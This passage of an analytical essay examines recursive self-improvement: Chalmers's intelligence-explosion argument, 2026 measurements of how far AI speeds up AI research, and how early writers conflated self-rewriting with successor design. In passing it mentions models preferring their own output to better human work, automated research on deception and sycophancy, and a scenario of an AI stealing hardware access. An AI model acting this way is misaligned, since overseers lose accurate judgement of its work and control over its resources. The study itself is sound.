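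The third premise describes the intelligence explosion. Chalmers supported it by induction, which means showing that whatever holds for one generation also holds for the next.

1. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or machine, AI₀.
2. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, so it can design a more intelligent system than any that AI₀ could design.
3. AI₀ was able to design AI₁. So AI₁ can design something more intelligent than itself, AI₂.
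4. The same reasoning takes AI₂ to AI₃, and so on.
5. If every generation is more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed ratio, enough generations will reach any level.

A hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations if each is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and seven if each is twice as intelligent. Chalmers noted that the steps only have to continue until they reach AI++.

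Step 2 relies on the proportionality thesis and is the weakest point in the argument. AI₁ could be more intelligent than its creator but no better at designing AI, or only slightly better, so that the gains shrink with each generation. Chalmers considered both possibilities and a third, that human intelligence is already close to the maximum. He thought the third unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of a limit.

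He took diminishing returns more seriously. He replied that small differences in design ability among people can make a very large difference to what they design. His example was Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that talent can matter enormously for a single invention. But the induction requires gains to continue after each generation has used up the easiest improvements to find, and a comparison between two people can't show that they will.

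Whether each increase in intelligence is "proportionate" also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that successive systems score 100, 110, 121 and 133, each about 10 percent above the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 2.00, 2.04, 2.08 and 2.12. The steps are now equal in size, so each is a smaller percentage increase than the one before. Chalmers acknowledged that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, and he asked only for a scale that fits people's intuitions about intelligence. But intuitions don't help much in deciding whether one superhuman system is 10 percent or 5 percent more intelligent than another.

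Chalmers therefore offered a version without general intelligence. It requires an ability that meets two conditions. People must be able to build a machine that has more of it than they do, and an increase in it must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. He suggested programming. If better programmers can create better programmers, programming skill will explode, and anything that depends closely enough on it will improve too. This version is easier to test, but it works only if creating a better programmer depends mostly on programming skill.

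*Against the singularity hypothesis* criticizes a claim with three components: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is supposed to grow through recursive self-improvement (RSI). If the proportionality thesis is false, meaning that increases in intelligence don't always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, then AI could design every new generation of AI and the accelerated growth and the break in history might still never happen.

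There is now a little experimental evidence on how much better AI speeds up AI research. Yudkowsky had posed a similar question about Intel, asking what would happen to the pace of chip design if someone gave the engineers better computers. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already works. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

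A better model therefore sped up one part of making models. Nobody can say how much more intelligent Fable 5 is than Opus 4.6, so it is impossible to tell whether the speedup was proportionate to the increase in intelligence. People also took part in every run, so the result applies to teams of people and AI, not to AI designing AI alone.

### What designing a successor involves today

Suppose the earlier system, which can keep track of only ten facts, is a trained neural network. To design a successor that can keep track of forty, it has five jobs to do.

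1. It chooses an architecture, meaning the number of weights and the arrangement of the arithmetic that uses them. This includes how much text the new network can take in at once.
2. It chooses the training data. A network won't learn to use a larger memory from short texts, so the data must include long ones in which early details matter later.
3. It chooses training tasks and a way of scoring them. If the tasks never require more than ten facts, the extra capacity may go unused.
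4. It runs the training. This means writing the code, dividing the work among many chips, noticing when something goes wrong and repairing it.
5. It judges the result. The new network may hold forty facts but have become worse at arithmetic, or it may have learned a trick that works only on the memory test.

A full training run is expensive, so designers try their ideas on small networks first. They then have to judge which results will also hold in a large network.

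AI has gone furthest in running the training. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52 as a speedup of real training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has. Claude also works on full-size systems. After a software upgrade made tens of thousands of training runs fail, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. In about two hours, it traced the failures to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three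 days.

AI plays a smaller part in choosing the architecture, data and tasks. One Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. People invented the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, the two large advances in architecture that the company mentions. But Anthropic says that ideas like these arrive years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude does this well.

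That reply supports the view that AI could do most of the work of designing a successor, but it fits poorly with the proportionality thesis. In the same passage, Anthropic writes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly they get results. If so, a designer that is twice as intelligent but has the same number of chips may progress at much less than twice the speed.

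### The evidence on judgement

Anthropic says the largest remaining gap is in judgement, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. If this gap persisted, it would seriously weaken Chalmers's version of the argument based on programming skill, because AI could become far better than people at programming and still need them to decide what to build.

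*Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, was the company's first published demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Claude studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model has to learn from the labels without learning the mistakes. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels, and in between according to the share of that gap it closes. For example, if the weak model were right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a score of 0.23 would mean the strong model reached 64.6 percent, and a score of 0.97 would mean it reached 79.4 percent.

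Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies proposed hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves. Each had a workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, a forum for sharing findings with the others and access to a server that scored its attempts.

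The comparison was uneven. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. More importantly, people chose the problem and how to score it. Anthropic notes in its technical report that this problem, unlike most alignment research, has an outcome that a test set can score. The agents could therefore try something, see the score and try again, and they rarely had to judge for themselves whether a result was worth having.

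The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment used a teacher with about half a billion weights and a student with about 4 billion, both very small by current standards. Anyone designing a successor has to predict which small-scale findings will hold at full scale, and the agents' best score was a poor basis for that prediction.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It judged the model's step better 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, the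 best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic points out that it deliberately chose moments where the researcher could have done better, so the comparison was not like-for-like. Even against these known mistakes, Opus 4.5 won only about half the time. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose a session contains only these two kinds of moment, and a model wins 64 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second. It would choose better than the researcher overall only if the researcher could have done better in more than about two thirds of the decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is still informative, because the models were tested on the same set of moments.

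Both of these studies come from the company that makes the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. This round covered six models and eleven tasks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarized it in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet".

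In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

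This last weakness would be serious in a system that had to judge its own successor. Epoch's tasks involve studying AI, not building it, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could manage a training run. But they do test work for which no server returns a score, and the models did much worse on them than Claude did on the weak-supervisor problem. The best average rose by 17 points in about a month, though, so a shortfall measured in November 2026 may not last long.

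Anthropic considers two explanations for why AI's judgement lags. AI may do badly at it for a while and then learn, as happened with explaining jokes. Or more computing power and data may not be enough to produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far. It also argues that AI would speed up its own development even without good judgement, since each researcher could direct far more work than before. This would be assisted research, because people would still choose the direction.

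Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A model that did all the work except choosing the goal would not qualify. In June 2026 the company wrote "We are not there yet" and added that RSI was not inevitable. The definition is looser than Chalmers's argument in one respect, because it doesn't require the successor to be a better designer than the system that made it. Chalmers's argument needs that condition for its induction to continue past one generation.

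A later Anthropic report, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, opens with "As AI begins to build itself". It describes how Claude, working on its own, trained other models to improve their results on public tests that researchers had written for failures such as deception and sycophancy.

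## AI that contributes to research led by people

Claude worked alone on those failures, but researchers had written the tests that measured its success. In assisted research, people still write those tests. Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge both expected machines to speed up research in this way, but they had very different ideas of what the machines would do.

### Artificial colleagues and amplified people

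Solomonoff worked on getting machines to draw general conclusions from examples. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he listed the milestones he expected AI research to reach. One was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, which no program had yet done. A later one was a machine that could solve problems about as well as a person in certain fields. He wanted its makers to start with mathematics and science, especially computer science.

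Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand people were responsible for the advances in computer science. He thought it would take little more than ten years after the first human-level machine to build ten thousand copies, which together would have about the capacity of the whole community of human computer scientists. The hardware would keep getting cheaper, and the first "artificial" computer scientists would help build the rest faster. Training the first machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little because its makers could copy the first machine's memory into it.

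Solomonoff used one quantity in his equations for the size of a "partly artificial" community of computer scientists, and assumed that doubling it would double the pace of progress. He still expected people to judge the results. He wrote that people would be foolish to use a new technology if the machines couldn't explain it in a way people understood.

Adding machines to people in this way works only if a machine can do a computer scientist's whole job. Suppose machines can do four fifths of it and 10,000 people have to do the rest. However many machines join them, the community can then do the work of at most 50,000 scientists, five times the original number, unless the machines learn to do more of the job.

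Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a route with no artificial colleagues at all. Vinge was a mathematician and science fiction writer who expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. Most people who discussed this had an AI project in mind, he wrote, but computers could also make people more capable, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably a much easier road than pure AI, because human beings already have working minds to build on. In his view, a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. (That wouldn't make the pair a superhuman researcher, since written tests have a top score and research doesn't.)

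Vinge wanted researchers to design for people and computers working as a team. He suggested letting them enter chess tournaments together, to find out whether the pair could beat either alone. He proposed displays and controls that would let a person's intuition guide a search through a huge space of possible solutions, the kind of problem programmers usually left to a machine. He also wanted decision-making software to take as much guidance from its users as it gave them.

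Some of this is broader than assisted research, because a faster network or a better discussion forum also makes people more capable without containing any AI. But Vinge observed that the developers of all these tools mostly didn't recognize them as steps toward superhuman intelligence. When people and tools improve together, no single machine has to become the researcher, and there is no obvious point at which the work passes from people to machines.

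Vinge also saw that progress in computers might depend on such tools. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most people at a 1992 workshop believed, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

### Scales for the AI's share

Yudkowsky's 2002 account of seed AI included a four-stage scale for how much of the work the AI does when people and AI both contribute.

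1. The AI makes, at most, the kind of changes an optimizing compiler makes. A programmer working with it does no better than a programmer with an ordinary compiler.
2. The AI understands a handful of components and improves them. This is a sign that the project is getting somewhere, but it doesn't significantly speed up the programming.
3. Development is "strongly" programmer-dominated. The AI may have taken over a significant part of the work, and may even need its own programming skill to keep functioning, but overall progress comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity.
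4. Development is "weakly" programmer-dominated. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvements. The programmers are better at it, or they get more working time because there are many of them or because the AI is slow.

After the list, Yudkowsky remarked that some readers would have noticed it was incomplete. In the obvious next stage, AI-driven development roughly equals human development, and in the stage after that, it exceeds human development. He had left both out because they led to subjects that AI researchers generally considered taboo.

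The AI does more work under strong domination than in the second stage. The move from strong to weak domination changes the kind of work it does, because it now contributes the sort of improvement that used to come only from people. Development would still be strongly programmer-dominated even if an AI wrote every line of a program, as long as people had all the ideas.

Yudkowsky used a separate scale for whether the AI's improvements lead to further ones. At the bottom, the AI has a few rigid routines and runs out of uses for them. Above that, it searches for improvements, but each equal step takes exponentially more computing power. Higher up, it always sees more improvements than it has time to make, but only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. At the top, its own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to see them. An AI can therefore do a large share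 of the work while people are still responsible for every real expansion of its abilities.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, looked for the point at which the balance tips. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he treated the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. If optimization power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast, but if both double, the pace doesn't change.

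Bostrom divided the effort to improve an AI system between the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. He defined the crossover as the point beyond which improvement comes mainly from the system's own actions, meaning that it contributes more than the other two combined. If the project contributes 50 units of effort and the rest of the world 30, a system that contributes 20 is well short of the crossover, which it reaches once it contributes more than 80.

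*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to this chapter, uses Google to illustrate the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its own staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5 percent of their working time, they save about 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback is small because almost everything Google needs for its work comes from elsewhere. If Google also drove its employees' cars, arranged their meals and organized their thoughts, a 10 percent improvement in all its services might make them nearly 10 percent more productive, and the feedback would become noticeable.

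The same guide's discussion includes a good objection to Bostrom's account of how a system reaches the crossover. He expected a promising system to attract more researchers and money. One participant agreed but pointed out that projects attract more effort all the time without coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need.

Bostrom's definition is also difficult because it adds up the contributions as if they were separate. In the earlier example of assisted research, engineers noticed that their system was losing facts, the system programmed six possible memory designs, and the engineers picked one. Nobody would have started on the problem without the engineers, who might have tried one design instead of six if they had worked without the system. It isn't clear what it would mean to say the system supplied 60 percent of the result.

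Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, avoided this difficulty in April 2026 by asking what would happen if either the humans or the AIs were removed. Cunningham quotes her three definitions. A sector reaches *adequacy* when AIs could "just barely" keep it going without humans. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise productivity, because working with them reduces output by more than they add.

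The numbers below are for an imaginary laboratory whose people, working without AI, always produce 90 units of progress a year.

| People and AI together | People alone | AI alone | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0 | None |
| 150 | 90 | 1 | Adequacy |
| 400 | 90 | 100 | Parity |
| 1,000 | 90 | 1,020 | Supremacy |

People can still be extremely useful at parity. In this example, the laboratory would lose three quarters of its output if they left. AI could also pass adequacy without anybody noticing, because no laboratory has a reason to send its researchers home to see whether it still produces 1 unit of progress.

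Cotra applied the three definitions to AI research and, separately, to the production of everything AI runs on, including chips and power plants. She thought AI research already seemed very close to adequacy.

### What the companies have measured

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a clear case of AI helping to make better AI. It is a coding agent that uses language models to guide an evolutionary search, in which better solutions become the starting point for further ones. It can work on neural network architectures, data-centre job scheduling and chip design. People define each problem and assess performance. A better chip or schedule helps them build the next model, but AlphaEvolve benefits only if they then run it on that model.

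Anthropic's figures from June 2026 cover a whole company. It estimated that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of new code that engineers had merged, meaning accepted into the company's main codebase. Before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company thinks 80 percent is an underestimate, because its tracing method misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they also count scripts and experimental code.

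Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The opening of the same article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would be a different comparison, since output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality.

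The two figures alone don't show that people were writing less code than before. If Claude wrote 80 percent of eight times the old volume, the remaining 20 percent is still 1.6 times as much code as engineers merged in 2024. People almost certainly were writing less, though, because Anthropic describes engineers as directing and reviewing instead of typing, and one employee had written no code for about five months.

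A third figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to their output without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

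The restriction to projects they would have worked on anyway matters because including other work can exaggerate the speedup. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its earlier rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The fixes were useful, yet counting them as four years saved would greatly overstate the speedup.

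Anthropic has also tracked how often Claude completes the tasks people give it. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted a session as a success only if the model clearly did the job without correction. People chose which tasks to give Claude, and Anthropic notes that changes in the workload can temporarily shift the success rate.

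A success rate is a better guide to research speed than a count of lines of code, but it still has to be converted into time saved. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take her three hours, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failed tasks by hand. The thirty hours of work would fall to about 27 at a 26 percent success rate and to about 12 at 76 percent. Nearly tripling the success rate would therefore raise her speed from 1.1 times to about 2.5 times what it would be without agents. If each check took two hours, using agents would save less than three hours at the higher success rate and add about twelve at the lower one.

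### From saved hours to faster research

If AI makes a researcher ten times faster at work that fills 32 hours of a 40-hour week, that work takes 3.2 hours. The other eight hours don't change, so the whole week's work takes 11.2 hours, and the researcher is about 3.6 times as fast overall.

In general, if a fraction *f* of the working time goes *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

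1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, this gives the 3.6 in the example. Making the AI faster soon adds little. Raising *s* from 10 to 100 increases the overall speedup only to 4.8, and it can never pass 5, because the eight hours the AI doesn't speed up are a fifth of the original week. The same limit holds back Solomonoff's partly artificial community when machines can do only four fifths of the job. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

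| Share of working time that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The formula can also be used to check the poll. To quadruple output on the same projects, AI has to speed up at least 75 percent of the working time, even if it makes that part instantaneous. If it makes that part ten times faster, it has to cover about 83 percent. An eightfold gain would require at least 87.5 percent. These shares are high for people who also hold meetings, read results and decide what to try next, which is one more reason to think the true gain was less than fourfold.

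Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to itself. As Claude increased the amount of code the company produced, human code review became a new bottleneck. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the part of the work AI doesn't speed up stays the same size. If the researcher in the example has to spend four extra hours a week reviewing what the AI produced, the week's work takes 15.2 hours, and the speedup falls from 3.6 to 2.6. The company now also has Claude review every proposed change. When it examined past incidents on its website claude.ai, it found that this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them.

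Waiting for experiments can matter even more. Suppose a project has five weeks of work and five weeks of training runs that don't overlap. If the work goes 3.6 times as fast, the project takes about 6.4 weeks instead of ten, a speedup of only about 1.6 times. The real effect is milder because researchers can usually do something else during a run.

The table bears on Anthropic's argument that AI would speed up its own development even without good judgement. The company expects "compounding acceleration" even if people keep the single-digit percentage of the work that sets direction. If people must always do 5 percent, the limit is a twentyfold speedup. That would be enormous, but each better model would add less than the one before as the company approached the limit, so the acceleration would fade unless AI also took over part of the last 5 percent. Compounding depends on *f* continuing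 to rise, and the work AI has yet to take over is mostly judgement, where the evidence for progress is weakest.

### Why a share of the code is not a share of the work

Anthropic's 80 percent can't be used as *f* in the formula, because it is a share of lines of code, while *f* is a share of the time the work took before AI sped any of it up.

An engineer who spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing code spends the other thirty reading it, finding bugs, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 80 percent of the lines, and every line used to take the same time, it saves at most eight hours. That is a fifth of the week, so *f* is 0.2 and the speedup can't exceed 1.25.

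Some lines also take much longer to write than others. A programmer can write a hundred routine lines in the time it takes to get one difficult line right, so if AI writes the routine ones, its share of the lines will be much larger than its share of the effort. AI's share of the lines also goes up when it uses more lines than a person would for the same job. But AI can also save time without writing anything that gets merged, for example by tracing a fault to its cause. When Claude found the debugging setting that was crashing Anthropic's training runs, it saved a person two to three days and may have changed almost no code. Judging by a count of lines alone, *f* could be far below 80 percent or somewhat above it.

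### Better measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and of the consequences. They argue that no single measure is enough, but that the measures can offset one another's weaknesses. Several of the measures would supply the quantities that the published figures leave out.

Finding *f* requires knowing how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this automatically with software on researchers' computers. A company that started tracking before it adopted AI could see which tasks came to take less time and whether review took up the time saved. The obstacles are building the software and protecting people's privacy.

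The most useful proposal for Cotra's milestones is an experiment in which people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI attempt the same research tasks. This gives one number for each of the first three columns in the imaginary laboratory's table. Chan and colleagues rate the experiment as only moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and their abilities vary, which makes results from different years hard to compare. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since long, ambiguous problems favour teams that include people, while well-defined ones favour AI alone. Parity on a set of eight-hour tasks would therefore be weak evidence of parity over a year of research.

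Other measures draw on a company's accounts and rules. If AI replaces researchers, computing should take up a growing share of research spending. If a researcher used $1,000 worth of AI a day, for example, that would add $250,000 to the computing bill over 250 working days. The share would also rise if the company trained larger models, so a rise wouldn't show on its own that AI had replaced anybody. Chan and colleagues also suggest a survey of how far AI takes part in major decisions, such as which lines of research to pursue and when to start a training run, along with a list of the actions AI may take without human approval. The survey and the list come closest to the definition of assisted research, since they would show whether people still set the direction and judge the results, however little of the other work they do.

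Some of the measures are better at tracking progress than at showing who is responsible for it. One is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score. If that fall speeds up, AI may be the cause, or the company may have hired better researchers. Headcount is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues read a fall in the number of researchers as a sign of automation, but a company whose researchers have each become four times as productive might reasonably hire more of them.

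Test scores on research tasks are the easiest measure to collect. Chan and colleagues treat them as leading indicators, which would rise before companies automate the work, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the proposed measures, including these scores, as lagging proxies. Both descriptions can be right. A high score shows what AI could do before a company has reorganized its work around it, but somebody has to write the test first, and most existing tests cover software engineering and neglect the choice of what to study.

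### Where the 2026 figures fall on Yudkowsky's scale

The evidence rules out the two lowest stages. In the second, AI does not significantly change the pace of programming. In METR's pilot study, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with a newer Claude model as with an older one, and changing models could hardly make that much difference if AI were contributing little. The poll of Anthropic's researchers supports the same conclusion, even after allowing for a lot of optimism in their answers.

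It is harder to choose between strong and weak programmer domination. Yudkowsky separated these two stages by the kind of improvement the AI makes. The best-known figures (more than 80 percent of the code, eight times the lines and four times the output) are of little help because they only measure amounts, and all of them could be true even if people had all the ideas.

Other evidence does help in choosing between strong and weak domination. The Anthropic employee who said that people have the ideas while models implement and test them described strong domination almost exactly. But in the weak-supervisor project, copies of Claude proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments, the kind of work people had done in the earlier attempt. In Anthropic's tests of research judgement, models also proposed the same kind of next step as researchers, though usually a worse one where the researcher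 had chosen well. That fits weak domination. By late 2026, then, development at the leading companies was strongly programmer-dominated in choosing what to work on, and weakly so in at least some of the research that follows.

AI already outperformed skilled people on some tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's test code far more than a skilled person could in a day's work. Yudkowsky had expected something like this. He noted that even a compiler can outperform a programmer at adjusting low-level code, because it never gets bored and can do far more work. He thought a more advanced AI might do the same at higher levels of design.

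He was less accurate about why people would stay ahead. One of his two explanations for weak domination was that the programmers might have more working time than the AI, either because there would be many of them or because the AI would be slow. But in 2026 the AI was fast, and companies could run as many copies as they had chips for. People stayed ahead only in parts of the work, and they did so for the other reason he gave, which was that they were better at it.

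This evidence doesn't establish whether AI's contribution has reached the two stages he left off the list. If the fourfold figure is right, Anthropic's research teams would produce a quarter of their current output without Claude. To reach parity in Cotra's sense, Claude would then have to produce more than a quarter of the current output with no people involved. Claude's 76 percent success rate on open-ended tasks doesn't measure this, because people chose the tasks. The weak-supervisor project comes closer, but it shows only what AI can do in the middle of a project, after people have decided what to study and how to score it.

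## How early texts ran the three meanings together, and who kept them apart

Yudkowsky's 2002 scale tracked how much of the work people were still doing. He paid less attention to whether an AI was changing itself or building something new, and later writers often treated the two as the same. Asking what changes, who changes it, and what people still do helps to separate the meanings in any passage.

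### From designing machines to rewriting a mind

Good's 1965 paper described machines that design other machines, but Yudkowsky cited it for recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky warned that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast and gave RSI as the obvious reason.

Yudkowsky's explanation begins with an AI that gets better at "writing the internal cognitive functions of an AI". That is skill at designing AI in general, which is what Good had in mind. But in the same sentence Yudkowsky concludes that "the AI can rewrite its existing cognitive functions to work even better". The change from "an AI" to "its" shifts the meaning from designing machines to self-rewriting.

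The step from one to the other requires assuming that an AI able to write some AI's cognitive functions can also read and replace its own. Good's paper doesn't include this assumption. It comes closest when he remarks in passing that a machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment, which is different from rewriting its cognitive functions.

Later paraphrases of Good vary in how closely they follow him. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credited him with the idea that machines would one day be smart enough "to make themselves smarter", which doesn't specify how. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky summarized Good's thesis as a machine intelligence that could "build a smarter version of itself". This is closer to Good's original, in which the machine also builds something.

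Yudkowsky also quoted Good's actual paragraph at the start of the 2013 paper, so he knew the wording. He probably thought the difference didn't matter for his purposes. The paper is about how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it invests in, whether that is a larger brain, a faster brain or a better mind design. In his fastest scenario, the AI might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal access to far more hardware.

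Bostrom's wording in *Superintelligence* fits two of the three processes. In the sentence, which Cunningham reprints, "an early version of the AI could design an improved version of itself". This could mean that the AI edits its own program and carries on as the improved version, or that it designs a separate system and remains as it was. The second reading is possible because an improved version can be a separate thing, as a carmaker's new model is.

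The ambiguity affects Bostrom's definition of the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. When machines design their successors, the definition works only if the whole line of machines counts as one system. If each generation is a separate system, no system improves itself, however much design work the machines do.

### How the encyclopedias shortened seed AI

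In his definition of seed AI, which Cunningham reprints, Yudkowsky lists self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement separately, and places true recursive self-improvement only late in development. An AI could therefore modify itself for a long time before it began to improve itself recursively.

The revision history of LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI shows how this account got shorter. An earlier version defined a seed AI as the starting point for a recursively self-improving AI and cautioned that some architectures, such as neural networks, might have a much harder time improving themselves. An editor later replaced both the definition and the caution with the simpler definition, in which the AI rewrites its own code without human help. "Starting point" had left open what the AI would change and how much people would help. The new definition specified both, and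 it contradicted the 2002 account by excluding human help.

The editor mentioned human intervention because the revised entry contrasts seed AI with IBM's question-answering system Watson and with Lenat's Cyc, which people improved by editing the source code themselves. That contrast is real, but it omits systems that people and AI improve together.

The wiki's separate entry on *recursive self improvement* kept a version of the caution, naming neural networks and large hand-coded projects such as Cyc as designs for which self-improvement would be harder. A third entry, LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion*, stretches the term much further. It describes an imaginary AI that invents nanotechnology and uses it to turn a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer. The entry counts this as the AI's "second act of recursive self-improvement", though the AI could do it without changing its own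 code. Such loose usage makes it easy to see why *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* includes the complaint that people often use "self-improving artificial intelligence" as "magic words" that explain everything.

| Passage | What changes | Who changes it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A new machine comes into being | An ultraintelligent machine | Build the first one |
| Minsky, 1966 | The program and its model of itself | The program | Devise a program with a genuine capacity for self-improvement |
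| Yudkowsky, 2002 | The AI's components, a few at a time | Programmers at first, then increasingly the AI | Most of the work in the early stages |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 chapter | The AI's own cognitive functions | The AI | The passage doesn't specify |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Hardware, speed or mind design | One AI or many | Much of the research, in the slower scenarios |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The AI, or a separate new version | An early version of the AI | The quoted sentence doesn't specify |
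| LessWrong, later entry on seed AI | The AI's source code | The AI | Create the starting conditions |

### Why the merging cost little at first

These writers probably ran the meanings together because they were often thinking of programs that people had written by hand. Suppose the system with the ten-fact memory is such a program, and it writes a routine that holds forty facts. It can load the routine into itself while it runs, which is self-rewriting. Or it can put the routine into a copy of its program and start the copy while the original keeps running, which is successor design. If it starts the copy and then shuts itself down, either term fits.

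In every case, writing the routine is the hard part, and copying the rest of the program takes almost no effort. A human programmer could also have added the same routine to the same file. For a program like this, the system, its code and its next version are nearly the same thing, so anyone predicting what the system could achieve had little reason to ask which process it would use.

Because neural networks are trained, "itself", "its code" and "its next version" now refer to three different things. A network can write the training code for its next version, but the training run produces new weights that the network didn't write and may not understand. The network's own weights don't change.

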